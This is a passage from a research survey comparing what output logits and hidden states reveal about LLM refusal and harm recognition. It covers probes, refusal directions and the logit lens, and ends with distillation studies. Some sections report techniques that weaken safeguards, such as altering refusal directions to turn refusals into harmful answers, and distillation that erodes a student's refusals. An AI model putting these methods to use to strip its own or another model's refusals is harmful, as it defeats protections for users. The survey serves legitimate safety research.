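For the "about 40 logits" result, Fedzechkina and colleagues chose a fixed list of tokens for each model, taking those whose logits rose highest on any question in the training data. The probe received the logits of all these tokens for every question, however unlikely some of them were. The result therefore does not mean that an API returning 40 tokens would reveal the target's colour 84% of the time.

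An API instead returns the 20 most likely tokens for each question, so the list changes from one question to the next. Suppose the token "blue" ranks 15th when the target is blue and 900th when it is red. A fixed list that includes "blue" gives its logit in both cases, while the API gives it only in the first. In the second case, the observer learns only that the logit is no higher than the lowest one on the API's list.

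To simulate an API, the researchers kept the 20 highest logits for each question and replaced all the others with the lowest of those 20. With the same list of about 40 tokens, accuracy for colour fell from 0.84 to 0.37. Longer lists raised it only to 0.48, because most of the added values were replacements. Some observers can see more than 20 logits, since vLLM, a widely used program for running open-weight models, can return any number of them.

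The researchers also varied the number of questions used to train probes for two CLEVR properties. With 100 questions, the probes did better than chance, even in the simulated API. Accuracy began to level off at around 5,000 questions. A refusal probe would probably take more work to train, because the CLEVR software records the colour of every object, while a refusal label requires generating a response and judging it. With 20 responses per prompt, 5,000 prompts would require 100,000 responses.

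### What carries over to refusal

Refusal affects the reply even more directly than image noise does, so the output logits should preserve it well. Even the top 20 should be enough if the model has a few stock refusal openings. The type of harm behind a refusal may be more like a background fact, because two refusals can open with the same words for different reasons. Any trace of the reason may be in the logits of unlikely tokens.

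The main difference is that a one-word answer is complete after one token, while whether a model refuses may not be determined until later in its reasoning or reply.

CLEVR also varies the properties of objects independently, so a probe can't identify colour by recognising size. In refusal data, harmful subjects and refusals rarely vary independently.

### Comparisons on harmful prompts and responses

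An older study, *The First to Know* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), comes closest to the Apple design. It trained linear probes to separate unsafe requests from safe ones written in a similar style, with an image accompanying each request. The probe on LLaVA-7B's first-token logits had an AUROC of 0.970. Probes on the middle layers did about as well or slightly better, while those on the last few layers did slightly worse.

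The result for the last layers is surprising, because the last hidden state determines the logits. It probably arose because Zhao and colleagues probed the hidden states one step later than the logits, after the model had generated its first token.

They also trained a probe on text embeddings (numerical summaries) from CLIP, a separate model that matches images with captions and does not write replies. This probe reached 0.958, so the wording of the requests was enough to identify nearly all the unsafe ones. The researchers found that many unsafe requests contained stock phrases that the safe ones lacked.

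In *ForeSight*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that use the beginning of a response to predict whether the full response will be harmful. They used responses from two models on five safety datasets and kept only the responses on which three judge models agreed. The table gives average F1 scores, out of 100, for four of the detectors. MULI is the regression on first-token logits that Hu and colleagues developed to detect toxic prompts.

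| Detector | What it reads | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | First 10 tokens of text | 45 | 48 |
| MULI | First-token logits | 54 | 49 |
| Latent Guard | Hidden states after the first token | 62 | 72 |
| ForeSight | The same, filtered and combined across layers | 73 | 77 |

The published scores for three of these detectors average the F1 for harmful responses and the F1 for harmless ones. Latent Guard's published scores appear to be the F1 for harmful responses only, so the table shows them converted to the same scale using Latent Guard's published accuracy. Without the conversion, Latent Guard's average for Qwen3-8B would be 49, and it would wrongly seem no better than MULI.

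Both hidden-state detectors did better than the one that reads logits, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from access to hidden states. The detectors differ in design, and the hidden states come from one step later, so they also reflect the first token of the reply. Some of the test sets contained very few harmful responses. On one, the published scores for Qwen3-8B are consistent with only one harmful response out of 94. The labels also group refusals with safe answers, since both are harmless.

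Another study found that a detector using only output probabilities did better than one using hidden states. In *Prefix Probing*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) scored each prompt by comparing the average log-probability per token of several refusal openings with that of several cooperative ones. They found suitable openings for each model with an automated search that used a small set of prompts. Across eight open-weight models, this method had average F1 scores of 78.6 to 86.1 for detecting harmful prompts, compared with 73.3 to 75.8 for HSF, a classifier trained on hidden states.

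The hidden states must also contain the information that prefix probing used, so HSF evidently failed to extract it. Comparing two different detectors can therefore make output probabilities look more informative than hidden states. Prefix probing also needs more than a top-20 list, because the observer must be able to get the log-probabilities of chosen phrases.

### Probes that predict refusal

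Probes on hidden states can predict refusals very accurately. Howard and colleagues trained their refusal probe on 1,000 prompts and tested it on 500 others, with an AUROC between 0.992 and 0.996 for all seven of their models. These figures may be slightly high because the researchers also used the 500 prompts to choose the layer. For Qwen2.5-7B, a list of refusal openings missed 44 refusals in this set, and the probe confidently identified 17 of them without any false alarms. The researchers did not train a probe on the logits, and such a probe might have identified the same refusals.

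In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) compared two probes for predicting whether the final answers of four reasoning models would be refusals. Both probes used only the first token of the reasoning trace. One used the last-layer hidden state at that token, and the other used only the token's identity.

| Model | AUROC from hidden state | AUROC from the token itself |
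|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.971 | 0.499 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 0.949 | 0.500 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.897 | 0.515 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.939 | 0.601 |

A single token reveals little, especially since the first word of a reasoning trace hardly varies. An observer with log-probabilities might do far better, because the model computes the logits for the second token from the hidden state that Ri and colleagues probed. The full logits should therefore contain nearly all the same information, but their study doesn't show how much of it would remain in a top-20 list.

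This accuracy is compatible with Yamaguchi and colleagues' finding that the trace has a strong effect, because the two studies used different kinds of prompts. Yamaguchi and colleagues' clearest examples came from prompts chosen because the outcome varied, while Ri and colleagues tested a broad mix of harmful and harmless prompts. A probe can score well on such a mix if the model treats most of the prompts consistently.

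### When a probe reads the topic

A probe can also reach a high AUROC by detecting the subject of a prompt. Howard and colleagues tested whether hidden states in Qwen2.5-7B reveal which of ten categories of harm a prompt belongs to. The average AUROC was already 0.903 at the first of the model's 28 blocks and rose only to 0.937 at the best block. If a model refuses most requests in some categories and few in others, a probe could predict many of its refusals from the category alone.

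Probes that rely on such cues often fail on new data. On Llama-3.1-8B, *ForeSight*'s detector had an average F1 of 73 when trained and tested on prompts from the same dataset, but 52 when the datasets differed. MULI's average fell from 54 to 46. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports a much larger drop for probes that detect harmful prompts. One probe's accuracy fell from 100% on a standard set of prompts to 27.5% on a version cleaned to control for surface patterns. The probes had mostly learned typical phrasing and trigger words.

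One way to measure this problem is to train a classifier on the prompt alone and see how much a hidden-state probe improves on it. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, did this for refusals caused by a lack of knowledge. He asked three small models factual questions and trained probes to predict whether a model would refuse or answer wrongly. He compared them with four classifiers that used only features of the question, such as its words, subject and expected difficulty.

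The hidden-state probe was more accurate than the best of these classifiers by 16.3 percentage points for Gemma 2 2B and 7.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B. For Llama 3.2 3B, the margin was 2.2 points, which is within the noise. The margins could differ for safety refusals, but these results show that a probe's accuracy alone is weak evidence of how much it has learned from the model's internal state.

### Decodable information may have no effect

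A probe can also succeed by reading information that the model doesn't use. In the Apple study, the logits contained facts about the background that had no practical effect on the probability of "Yes" or "No".

Kazei found a similar case for refusal in Qwen3-1.7B using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a hidden state into many features. One feature, linked to words such as "Sorry", was active in 97% of refusals. However, adding it to the hidden state never made the model open with an apology, and the model's normal refusals didn't contain one. Adding another feature, linked to the word "As", made a refusal opener the most likely first token for all 30 questions tested, which the model had originally answered wrongly.

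Nearly all the model's refusals began "As of my knowledge cutoff". When Kazei used the model's output matrix to convert the probe's direction into token scores, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all forms of "as". The probe was therefore mostly detecting the first word of the coming refusal, which an observer could also see in the output probabilities.

Even this direction controlled the opening more than the refusal itself. Pushing the hidden state strongly along it produced a refusal opener for every question, but only 30% of the full responses were refusals, and in the rest the model went on to answer. A direction's accuracy also poorly predicted its causal effect. Of the six directions Kazei compared, a probe direction found before normalisation separated refusals from wrong answers as well as any other, but had the weakest effect on the output.

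### How to run the comparison on refusal

A direct test would keep the model, prompts, token position and type of probe the same, and change only the probe's input, either output logits or hidden states. The last token of the chat template is a suitable position. *EmoRSS* (2026) compares it with the last token of the user's message in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Probes at the two positions predicted refusal about equally well in the early layers, but from the middle of the model onwards, probes at the end of the template did better.

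| Access level | Input to the probe |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | The words of the prompt, or an embedding from a separate model |
| Sampled text | The first few tokens of one response, or the share of refusals in a small sample |
| Top-k log-probabilities | The top 20 values, with all others set to the lowest visible value |
| Full logits | The centred log-probability of every token |
| Internal states | The hidden state at each layer |

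The prompts should include many harmful requests that the model answers and many harmless ones that it refuses. Otherwise, a probe that detects harm will score nearly as well as one that detects refusal. Researchers could start with Howard and colleagues' 2,650 prompts from three public datasets, about half of which a model should refuse. Estimating each prompt's refusal probability from 50 responses would require generating and judging 132,500 responses. The text probe must not read the same responses that supply the labels.

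The test set should contain only topics that are absent from the training set, so that a probe trained on requests about weapons and fraud, for example, has to predict refusals about medicine. Different wordings of the same request also need to stay in the same set. *EmoRSS* groups prompts with the same core meaning and never splits a group between training and testing.

The probes' inputs range from 20 log-probabilities to more than 100,000 logits. Ri and colleagues compressed each hidden state to 100 numbers before training their probe, and researchers could do the same with the full logits. They should also choose the best layer on prompts that aren't used in the final comparison, because the highest of about 30 layer scores will be somewhat inflated by chance.

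Comparing a probe trained on the top 20 log-probabilities with one trained on the full logits would show how much information is lost to an API's limit. Comparing the full-logit probe with one trained on the best layer's hidden states would show how much is available only inside the model at that position. For reasoning models, researchers would need to repeat the test at several points in the trace and at the start of the final answer.

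## How the internal refusal signal relates to harm recognition and to the output

A refusal consists of tokens, so whatever causes it inside a model must affect the output probabilities by the time the model writes it. But a model can recognise that a request is harmful and answer anyway, so this recognition doesn't have to affect the probabilities. How much of the recognition an observer can read from the probabilities depends on how closely the model links harm to refusal, and on what information its last layers keep.

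### Computing a refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the hidden states at every layer and at every template token after the instruction. For each layer and position, they subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

Here $A$ is the set of harmful instructions, $B$ is the set of harmless ones and $h(x)$ is the hidden state for instruction $x$. A model with 32 layers and five template tokens has 160 candidate directions. Among those that changed little else, Arditi and colleagues kept the one with the strongest effect on refusal in a separate set of prompts. They tested 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and in all of them, changing the hidden states along the chosen direction changed whether the model refused, which is causal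 evidence that a probe's accuracy can't provide.

The direction represents different things depending on which prompts go into the two averages. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, one that rises with the harmfulness of the request and one that rises when the model is about to refuse.

| Group of prompts | Average hidden state | Score along (3, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | (4, 3) | 4.99 |
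| Harmful, answered | (4, 1) | 3.88 |
| Harmless, refused | (1, 3) | 2.50 |
| Harmless, answered | (1, 1) | 1.39 |

If a researcher uses only harmful prompts that the model refuses and harmless prompts that it answers, the data cover only the top and bottom rows of the table. Subtracting the hidden states in these rows gives the direction (3, 2), which mixes harm with refusal. The score in the last column is the dot product of the hidden state with (3, 2), divided by the direction's length of 3.61. Harmful requests that the model answers score higher than harmless requests that it refuses, so as a measure of refusal, the direction ranks these two groups in the wrong order.

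With equal numbers of prompts from all four groups, the researcher could separate refusal from harm. The average for refused prompts minus the average for answered ones is (0, 2), which reflects only refusal. The average for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones is (3, 0), which reflects only harm.

Averages can also reflect differences unrelated to either property. Kazei compared factual questions that Qwen3-1.7B declined to answer with questions it answered wrongly. The difference between the two averages pointed 63° away from the direction his probe found. He attributes this to the averages also reflecting the questions' topics and how recent their subjects were.

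### One direction across languages, several kinds of refusal

Refusal directions are similar across languages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless prompts into 13 languages besides English. The refusal directions they computed in different languages were roughly parallel, and the English direction affected refusal in all the other languages. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai also affected refusal across languages.

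To calculate first-token scores, Wang and colleagues had to find the usual refusal openers separately in each language. An observer who relies on the output therefore needs a new word list for each language, while someone with access to hidden states can reuse one direction.

Although the languages share a refusal direction, the models answered harmful requests more often in some languages than in English. Wang and colleagues found that the hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts were often closer together in other languages, which weakens the refusal signal.

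Refusal also involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* covers eleven categories of refusal, including refusals of requests that are harmful, lack necessary information or exceed the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for any two categories typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for refusals of unclear or impossible requests. A direction could come from as few as 32 prompts that called for a refusal and 32 that did not, so noise may account for some of the differences.

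Strengthening any of the eleven directions had much the same effect on how often the model refused, for both harmful and harmless prompts. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced, such as citing a policy or asking for missing information. But they are not fully interchangeable, since the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of unclear and impossible requests after the researchers removed the safety direction.

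The wording of a refusal can affect measurements taken from the output. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that changing one group of refusal features in a late layer of Gemma 2 9B shifted some refusals from first-person statements such as "I cannot provide" to third-person warnings about the request. A first-token score that counts only "I" would fall after such a change, even for responses that still declined.

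### How the signal becomes words

The logit lens applies a model's final normalisation and output matrix to a hidden state from an earlier layer. It shows which tokens would be most probable if the remaining layers left that state unchanged.

Howard and colleagues used it to follow the word "sorry" through the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B in refusals of 17 harmful prompts. "Sorry" was the top token in none of the refusals at layer 18, in 14 at layer 22, and in all 17 by layer 23. The word that begins the actual refusal, such as "cannot", was the top token in none at layer 18 and in 10 at layer 22.

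This doesn't mean that the model decides to refuse at block 22, and Howard and colleagues say their measurement doesn't locate the decision. All 17 refusals began "I'm sorry, but I", so the model had already written "I'm" when it predicted "sorry", and the decision may have come earlier in the sequence.

The logit lens also reads middle layers as if they stored information in the same format as the last one, so it can miss signals stored differently. The tuned lens learns a separate translation for each layer. This difference between the lenses may partly explain why "I" began to rise as early as layer 11 of Llama 3.1 8B in the multiple-choice study, although the model and the token also differed.

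*First Token Matters* (2026) applies the logit lens at the start of the reasoning trace and reports that typical refusal openers, such as "I" and "Sorry", fell in the rankings in the late layers whether or not the model eventually refused. In the last layer, "Okay" had a probability of 0.55 and "Alright" had 0.45, which left almost nothing for "I". Yet Ri and colleagues, who studied other reasoning models, accurately predicted refusals from the last layer's hidden state at the first token of the trace. The last layer can therefore contain information about a coming refusal that the probabilities of refusal openers don't show.

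Kazei's probe for admissions of ignorance in Qwen3-1.7B was linked much more directly to the first word of the reply, because it mostly detected the "As" that opens these refusals. The next token on the probe's list, after the forms of "as", was "there", which began the second most common opening.

Kazei also started replies with a refusal opener without changing any hidden states. About a third of them became refusals, roughly the same share as when he changed the hidden state along the probe's direction. The direction may therefore affect refusal only by changing the first token, which an observer with log-probabilities could see. The test used only 30 questions, so it could have missed a moderate difference between the two methods. The refusals it studied were admissions of ignorance, and Kazei did not test whether safety refusals depend on the same direction.

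A change in the first-token probabilities doesn't always change the response. Foo and Lee altered the refusal direction in four audio models, which lowered the average margin between refusal and answer openers by 5.6 to 7.7. The intervention turned 75% of refusals into harmful answers in Qwen2.5-Omni, 49% in Voxtral, 10% in Ultravox and none in DeSTA2.5.

The models' starting margins may explain much of this difference. Subtracting the average change from the average starting margin gives about −0.3 for Qwen2.5-Omni and −1.5 for Voxtral, but 2.2 for DeSTA2.5 and 5.4 for Ultravox. DeSTA2.5 and Ultravox, which mostly kept refusing, may therefore still have favored a refusal opener. This is a rough check, because the starting margins and the changes come from separate runs.

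### Recognising harm without refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested whether a model's recognition of harm is the same as its decision to refuse. They examined hidden states at the last token of the user's request and the last token of the chat template. They sorted plainly worded requests into the same four groups as in the two-number example.

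At each position, Zhao and colleagues located the cluster of refused harmful requests and the cluster of answered harmless ones. They then checked which of these clusters the answered harmful requests were closer to, and did the same for the refused harmless ones.

| Group | Closer cluster at the end of the request | Closer cluster at the end of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests the model answered | Refused harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
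| Harmless requests the model refused | Answered harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

The hidden states grouped requests by harmfulness at the end of the request, and by how the model went on to respond at the end of the template. The directions for harm and refusal were also dissimilar, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also tests another explanation, that the states at the end of the template still represent harm and the model has misjudged some requests. Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The model normally answered "No" for harmless requests. Shifting the hidden states along the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but shifting them along the refusal direction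 did not.

The change to "Certainly" is good evidence that the harm direction affects how the model judges a request, because a direction that only produced refusals would probably not cause it. The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence, because "No" is also a way to refuse. In slides about the study, Zhao and colleagues show that shifting harmful requests along the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". The refusal direction may therefore push the model towards "No" however it judges the request.

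In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, one of the researchers described "refusal direction" as mainly a name for what the direction does, and suggested that it may produce refusal words without representing the idea of declining. If so, the direction is close to the output, and it should be clearly visible in the logits.

The test with the added question gave mixed results in other models. When Reblitz-Richardson repeated it, the harm direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's answers. It initially reversed 23% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers, but none in a stricter version of the test that compared it with random directions of the same size.

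A model can still represent harm after it stops refusing. Zhao and colleagues found that the harm representation changed little when further training made a model accept harmful requests, and that some prompts designed to get around safety training weaken the refusal signal while leaving the harm signal strong. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, separated harmful from harmless requests with a linear direction in 12 models, including base models and chat models whose refusal behavior had been removed. As with any probe, part of this separation could reflect the subject or wording of the requests rather than their harmfulness.

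Zhao and colleagues add that harm directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. Detecting a coming refusal in the output may therefore reveal little about which kind of harm prompted it.

### What refusal depends on

Reblitz-Richardson found a similar separation in GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model. The harm direction at the end of the request and the refusal direction at a later position had a cosine similarity of 0.16. The two directions were nearly perpendicular but not unrelated, since random directions in a space of about 3,000 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude.

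The similarity between the two directions depends on where they are computed. When Reblitz-Richardson computed both at the end of the request, it was 0.977. He considers this uninformative because the two calculations shared prompts, the same problem that produced the mixed direction (3, 2) in the two-number example. Inside the reasoning trace, where the overlap was smaller, the similarity was 0.49.

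In his main experiment, he tested which information a refusal depends on, using OLMo-3-7B and 42 pairs of closely matched requests that led the model to opposite moral judgments. He transferred part of the hidden state from one request in a pair to the other and measured how much of the full difference in the refusal signal, and in the signal for moral judgment, moved with it. The parts he transferred came from a subspace that represents moral content, which he had found using moral stories, fables and everyday ethical statements.

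| Part of the hidden state transferred | Share of refusal effect | Share of moral judgment effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dimension of the moral subspace | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 dimensions | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 dimensions | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 dimensions | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| Harm direction alone | 0.33 | Not reported |

Adding more moral information kept increasing the effect on moral judgment, but the effect on refusal leveled off at about what the harm direction produced alone. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a narrow harm signal and not on most of what the model represents about right and wrong. About three-quarters of the refusal effect came from outside the moral subspace.

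The sample was small. His estimate of the gap between judgment and refusal was 0.21, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. OLMo-3 is also an unusual model for studying refusal, since it refused only about 17% of the most harmful requests in one of his tests.

Llama-3.1-8B did not fit the pattern. At a comparable layer, the moral subspace accounted for 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgment, while the harm direction alone accounted for 0.59 of the effect on refusal. Refusal in Llama therefore seems to draw on much broader moral information. The result for Qwen2.5-7B fell in between, but it rests on only 19 pairs. For GPT-OSS-20B, the evidence that refusal depends on harm is only correlational. Reblitz-Richardson regards OLMo-3 as his one causal test and the other models as checks on whether the pattern is consistent.

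Because of these differences, two requests could have the same refusal probability in a model like OLMo-3 even though the model represents one as much more wrong than the other. In a model like Llama, the refusal probabilities of two such requests may differ more.

### Harm and refusal in the late layers

The similarity between the two directions also changes from layer to layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computed both directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. The directions were most similar at around layer 12. Their similarity fell in the late layers, and by layer 27 of 32 they were nearly perpendicular.

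Chua and colleagues took the harm direction from the end of the request and the refusal direction from the end of the template, but used the same two sets of prompts for both. The refusal direction could therefore include some harm information. The model may also store the same information differently at the two positions, which would make the directions look unrelated.

A second comparison makes these explanations less likely. Chua and colleagues also computed harm and refusal directions from the first 32 tokens of responses. For refusal, they compared refusing and harmful responses to the same prompts, so the subject of the request could not explain the difference. At layer 27, the harm directions from prompts and responses were similar, as were the two refusal directions. The harm and refusal directions remained nearly perpendicular to each other. The researchers report the same structure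 in five model families.

The middle layers may use information about harm to help determine whether to refuse, and the harm and refusal signals may then separate. Foo and Lee's results suggest that the earliest layers have less influence on this decision. In Qwen2.5-Omni, they could distinguish harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly at layer 8, but changing the direction there lowered the refusal margin by only 0.1, compared with 7.1 at layer 16. However, their harmless prompts followed fixed templates, so some of the information in the early layers may have been about phrasing.

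Chua and colleagues also followed the harm signal while models wrote harmful answers. In some cases, the signal was weak after the prompt but strong during the answer, and they conclude that the model recognises harmful content as it writes it. In others, it stayed fairly weak throughout. They computed the harm direction for responses by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, so it may partly track the subject of the text. This signal also gives an observer less new information, because anyone who can read the answer can judge whether it is harmful.

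### Whether harm recognition leaves a trace in the logits

It is harder to tell what a model recognised before it began a harmful answer. The output at that point may show no sign of this recognition, or the logits may show a faint one.

Much of the detail about a request may not reach the last template token, which produces the first-token logits. Zhao and colleagues found that, at this token, harmful requests that the model answered resembled harmless ones that it answered. Reblitz-Richardson found that hidden states there varied mainly along 8 to 15 dimensions in the four models he studied. At tokens within the request, the number was more than 33 in the three models for which he reports it. However, information can survive in dimensions that vary very little.

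*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines a more direct link between harm and refusal words in a multilingual model. Strengthening the harm signal at layer 10 raised the log-probability of refusal tokens by 1.7 at that layer, but the increase disappeared within about two layers. At layer 18, the log-probability was −39.7 with the stronger signal and −38.4 without it. Keeping the signal strong throughout the response did make the model refuse. A harm signal can therefore influence a response over many tokens without making a refusal opener more likely at the start.

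These findings mostly concern the refusal signal and refusal words. Harm recognition could still affect the logits of other tokens. In the earlier worked example of an output matrix, the hidden state was (2, 1), and the vectors of the tokens "I", "Sure", "Here" and "The" were (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 1) and (0, −1). If recognising harm added (1, 1) to this state, the logits of "I" and "Sure" would each rise by 1, the logit of "The" would fall by 1, and the logit of "Here" would stay the same.

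| | State (2, 1) | State (3, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "I" | 2 | 3 |
| Logit of "Sure" | 1 | 2 |
| Logit of "Here" | −1 | −1 |
| Logit of "The" | −1 | −2 |
| Gap between "I" and "Sure" | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of "The" | 0.034 | 0.005 |

The gap between the refusal opener and the answer opener stays the same, so a margin based on these two words does not show the change. An observer with full logits could detect that the probability of "The" falls by a factor of seven, but one who saw only the top two tokens could not measure that probability separately.

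Real models probably retain some trace of this kind. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harm direction was still present five layers before the output, and full logits preserve nearly everything in the last hidden state. Fedzechkina and colleagues found such traces of irrelevant facts about images, and Hu and colleagues found signs of toxic prompts in the logits of unlikely tokens. However, Hu and colleagues used both refused and answered prompts, so their results don't isolate harm recognition in requests that the model answers.

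When a model complies with a request, the probabilities of refusal openers probably reveal little about whether it recognized harm. The full logits likely reveal more, but a list of the top 20 tokens would probably omit much of that information. Researchers could test this by comparing logit probes with hidden-state probes only on requests the model answered, using harmful and harmless requests on the same subjects.

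An observer who sees only text can still ask the model whether a request is harmful, as Zhao and colleagues did. But adding that question changes the prompt, so the answer may not reflect what the model recognised when it replied to the original request.

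## What students learn about refusing from a teacher's ordinary answers

A probe can detect signs of a coming refusal in a model's logits, but it detects only the property that researchers trained it to predict. Distillation tests the outputs more broadly because the student is also a language model and may learn anything from them that affects what it writes. If training on a teacher's outputs makes a student refuse as the teacher does, those outputs carried the disposition to refuse.

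The opposite result is harder to interpret, because the training prompts may never have brought out the teacher's tendency to refuse, or the student may have failed to learn something the outputs did contain. For example, *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) reports that standard distillation makes a student's own predictions less varied than the teacher's, while separately trained students still differ from one another. If a teacher refuses a borderline request 60% of the time, one student might therefore refuse it almost every time while another almost always answers.

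### Dark knowledge

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean popularised distillation in 2015 with *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They trained small networks to match the probabilities that a larger network gave to every possible answer, including the wrong ones. Hinton called the information in these probabilities "dark knowledge".

Suppose a teacher classifies a photograph of a dog, with logits of 5 for "dog", 2 for "wolf" and −3 for "car".

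| Class | Correct label | Teacher's probability, temperature 1 | Teacher's probability, temperature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0.952 | 0.622 |
| Wolf | 0 | 0.047 | 0.294 |
| Car | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.084 |

Under the label, "wolf" and "car" are equally wrong. The teacher's probabilities show that the photograph looks much more like a wolf than a car. At a temperature of 1, both probabilities are too small to affect the student's training much, but raising the temperature to 4 gives them more weight.

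Distillation often combines the label and the teacher's probabilities in one loss, the quantity that training reduces. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, write it as:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\, H\big(y, \sigma(z_s)\big) + \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\sigma(z_t/T) \,\|\, \sigma(z_s/T)\big)$$

Here $z_s$ and $z_t$ are the student's and teacher's logits, $\sigma$ is the softmax function, $T$ is the temperature and $y$ is the correct label. The first term is the negative logarithm of the student's probability for the correct label. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's softened probabilities and the student's, and $\alpha$ sets the weight on the teacher's probabilities. Hinton and his co-authors also multiplied the second term by $T^2$ to keep its influence from shrinking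 at high temperatures.

Suppose a teacher is about to answer a harmless chemistry question and gives "Sure" a probability of 0.95 and "I" a probability of 0.04 as the first token. A student that is trained on the teacher's text usually gets only "Sure", while one trained on its logits also gets the 0.04, which may reflect a slight tendency to begin a refusal such as "I can't".

### How much students learn from the teacher

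Dark knowledge is a common explanation for why distilled students do better than students trained on labels alone. Mason-Williams and colleagues tested this by training more than 4,000 small image, audio and text models. They compared distilled students with two controls. One had no teacher, and the other was distilled in the same way from a "teacher" that gave every class the same probability and so provided no information.

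The uninformative teacher often produced the most accurate students. In a test on recordings of spoken commands, average accuracy was 87.0% with no teacher, 88.7% with the best real-teacher setting and 89.2% with the best uninformative one. Much of the benefit of distillation may therefore come from discouraging overconfident predictions, which requires no knowledge from the teacher.

When students became more like their teachers, they mostly picked up the teachers' errors. In one image test, distillation raised students' agreement with the teacher's wrong predictions by about 12 percentage points over the best control, much more than it raised agreement with the correct ones. Part of this difference may arise because models trained on the same labels already agree on most of the images the teacher gets right, which leaves less room for agreement to increase. Higher temperatures made students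 less similar to their teachers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that softened probabilities help transfer knowledge.

These were not chat models, so the study didn't measure refusal, but refusal studies need similar controls. If training on comparable data from another source would have caused the same change in a student's refusal rate, the change is not evidence about the teacher's outputs.

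### Students trained on benign answers

AI companies have a practical interest in this question, because competitors can train on their models' outputs without permission. The Frontier Model Forum's industry brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) distinguishes adversarial from authorised distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) states that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards". The student does lack any safeguard that runs as a separate filter, because the filter is not part of the model it imitates. Experiments are needed to determine whether the student learns to refuse.

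Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, trained Llama 3 8B, a general-purpose model, to copy a medical teacher model, Meditron-7B. They used the text of 25,000 of Meditron's answers to ordinary medical questions and included no examples of refusals. They gave 50 harmful medical requests to Meditron, the original Llama and the trained Llama.

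| Model | Declined to give a substantive answer | Responses labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B (teacher) | 86% | 66% |
| Llama 3 8B before training | 22% | 46% |
| Llama 3 8B after training | 6% | 86% |

The two columns are hard to reconcile because at least 52% of the teacher's responses must have been labeled both as declining and as unsafe. One or both sets of labels may therefore contain many errors.

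Llama, the student, clearly didn't learn to refuse as often as Meditron, but it refused few requests to begin with. It declined 11 of the 50 requests before training and 3 afterwards. It also didn't imitate Meditron closely on ordinary medical questions. Its answers were less similar to Meditron's after training than before, with scores falling from 0.50 to 0.42 on BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning. Because the student copied Meditron's ordinary answers so poorly, this result is weak evidence about whether those answers contain information about refusal.

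In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) started with safety-trained students. The students learned from 11,435 harmless instructions, with half the weight on reference answers and half on the teacher's full next-token probabilities. Teacher and student read the instructions in their usual chat template in one version and as plain text, without the template's special tokens, in the other. The researchers tested all the students in the chat template. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each student answered.

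| Student | Test | Before distillation | After plain-text distillation | After chat-template distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

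Distillation on harmless tasks weakened refusal in most cases, and using the chat template weakened it further. Budathoki and colleagues suggest that the template's special tokens are closely tied to refusal, and that training on harmless answers in the same format weakens this connection.

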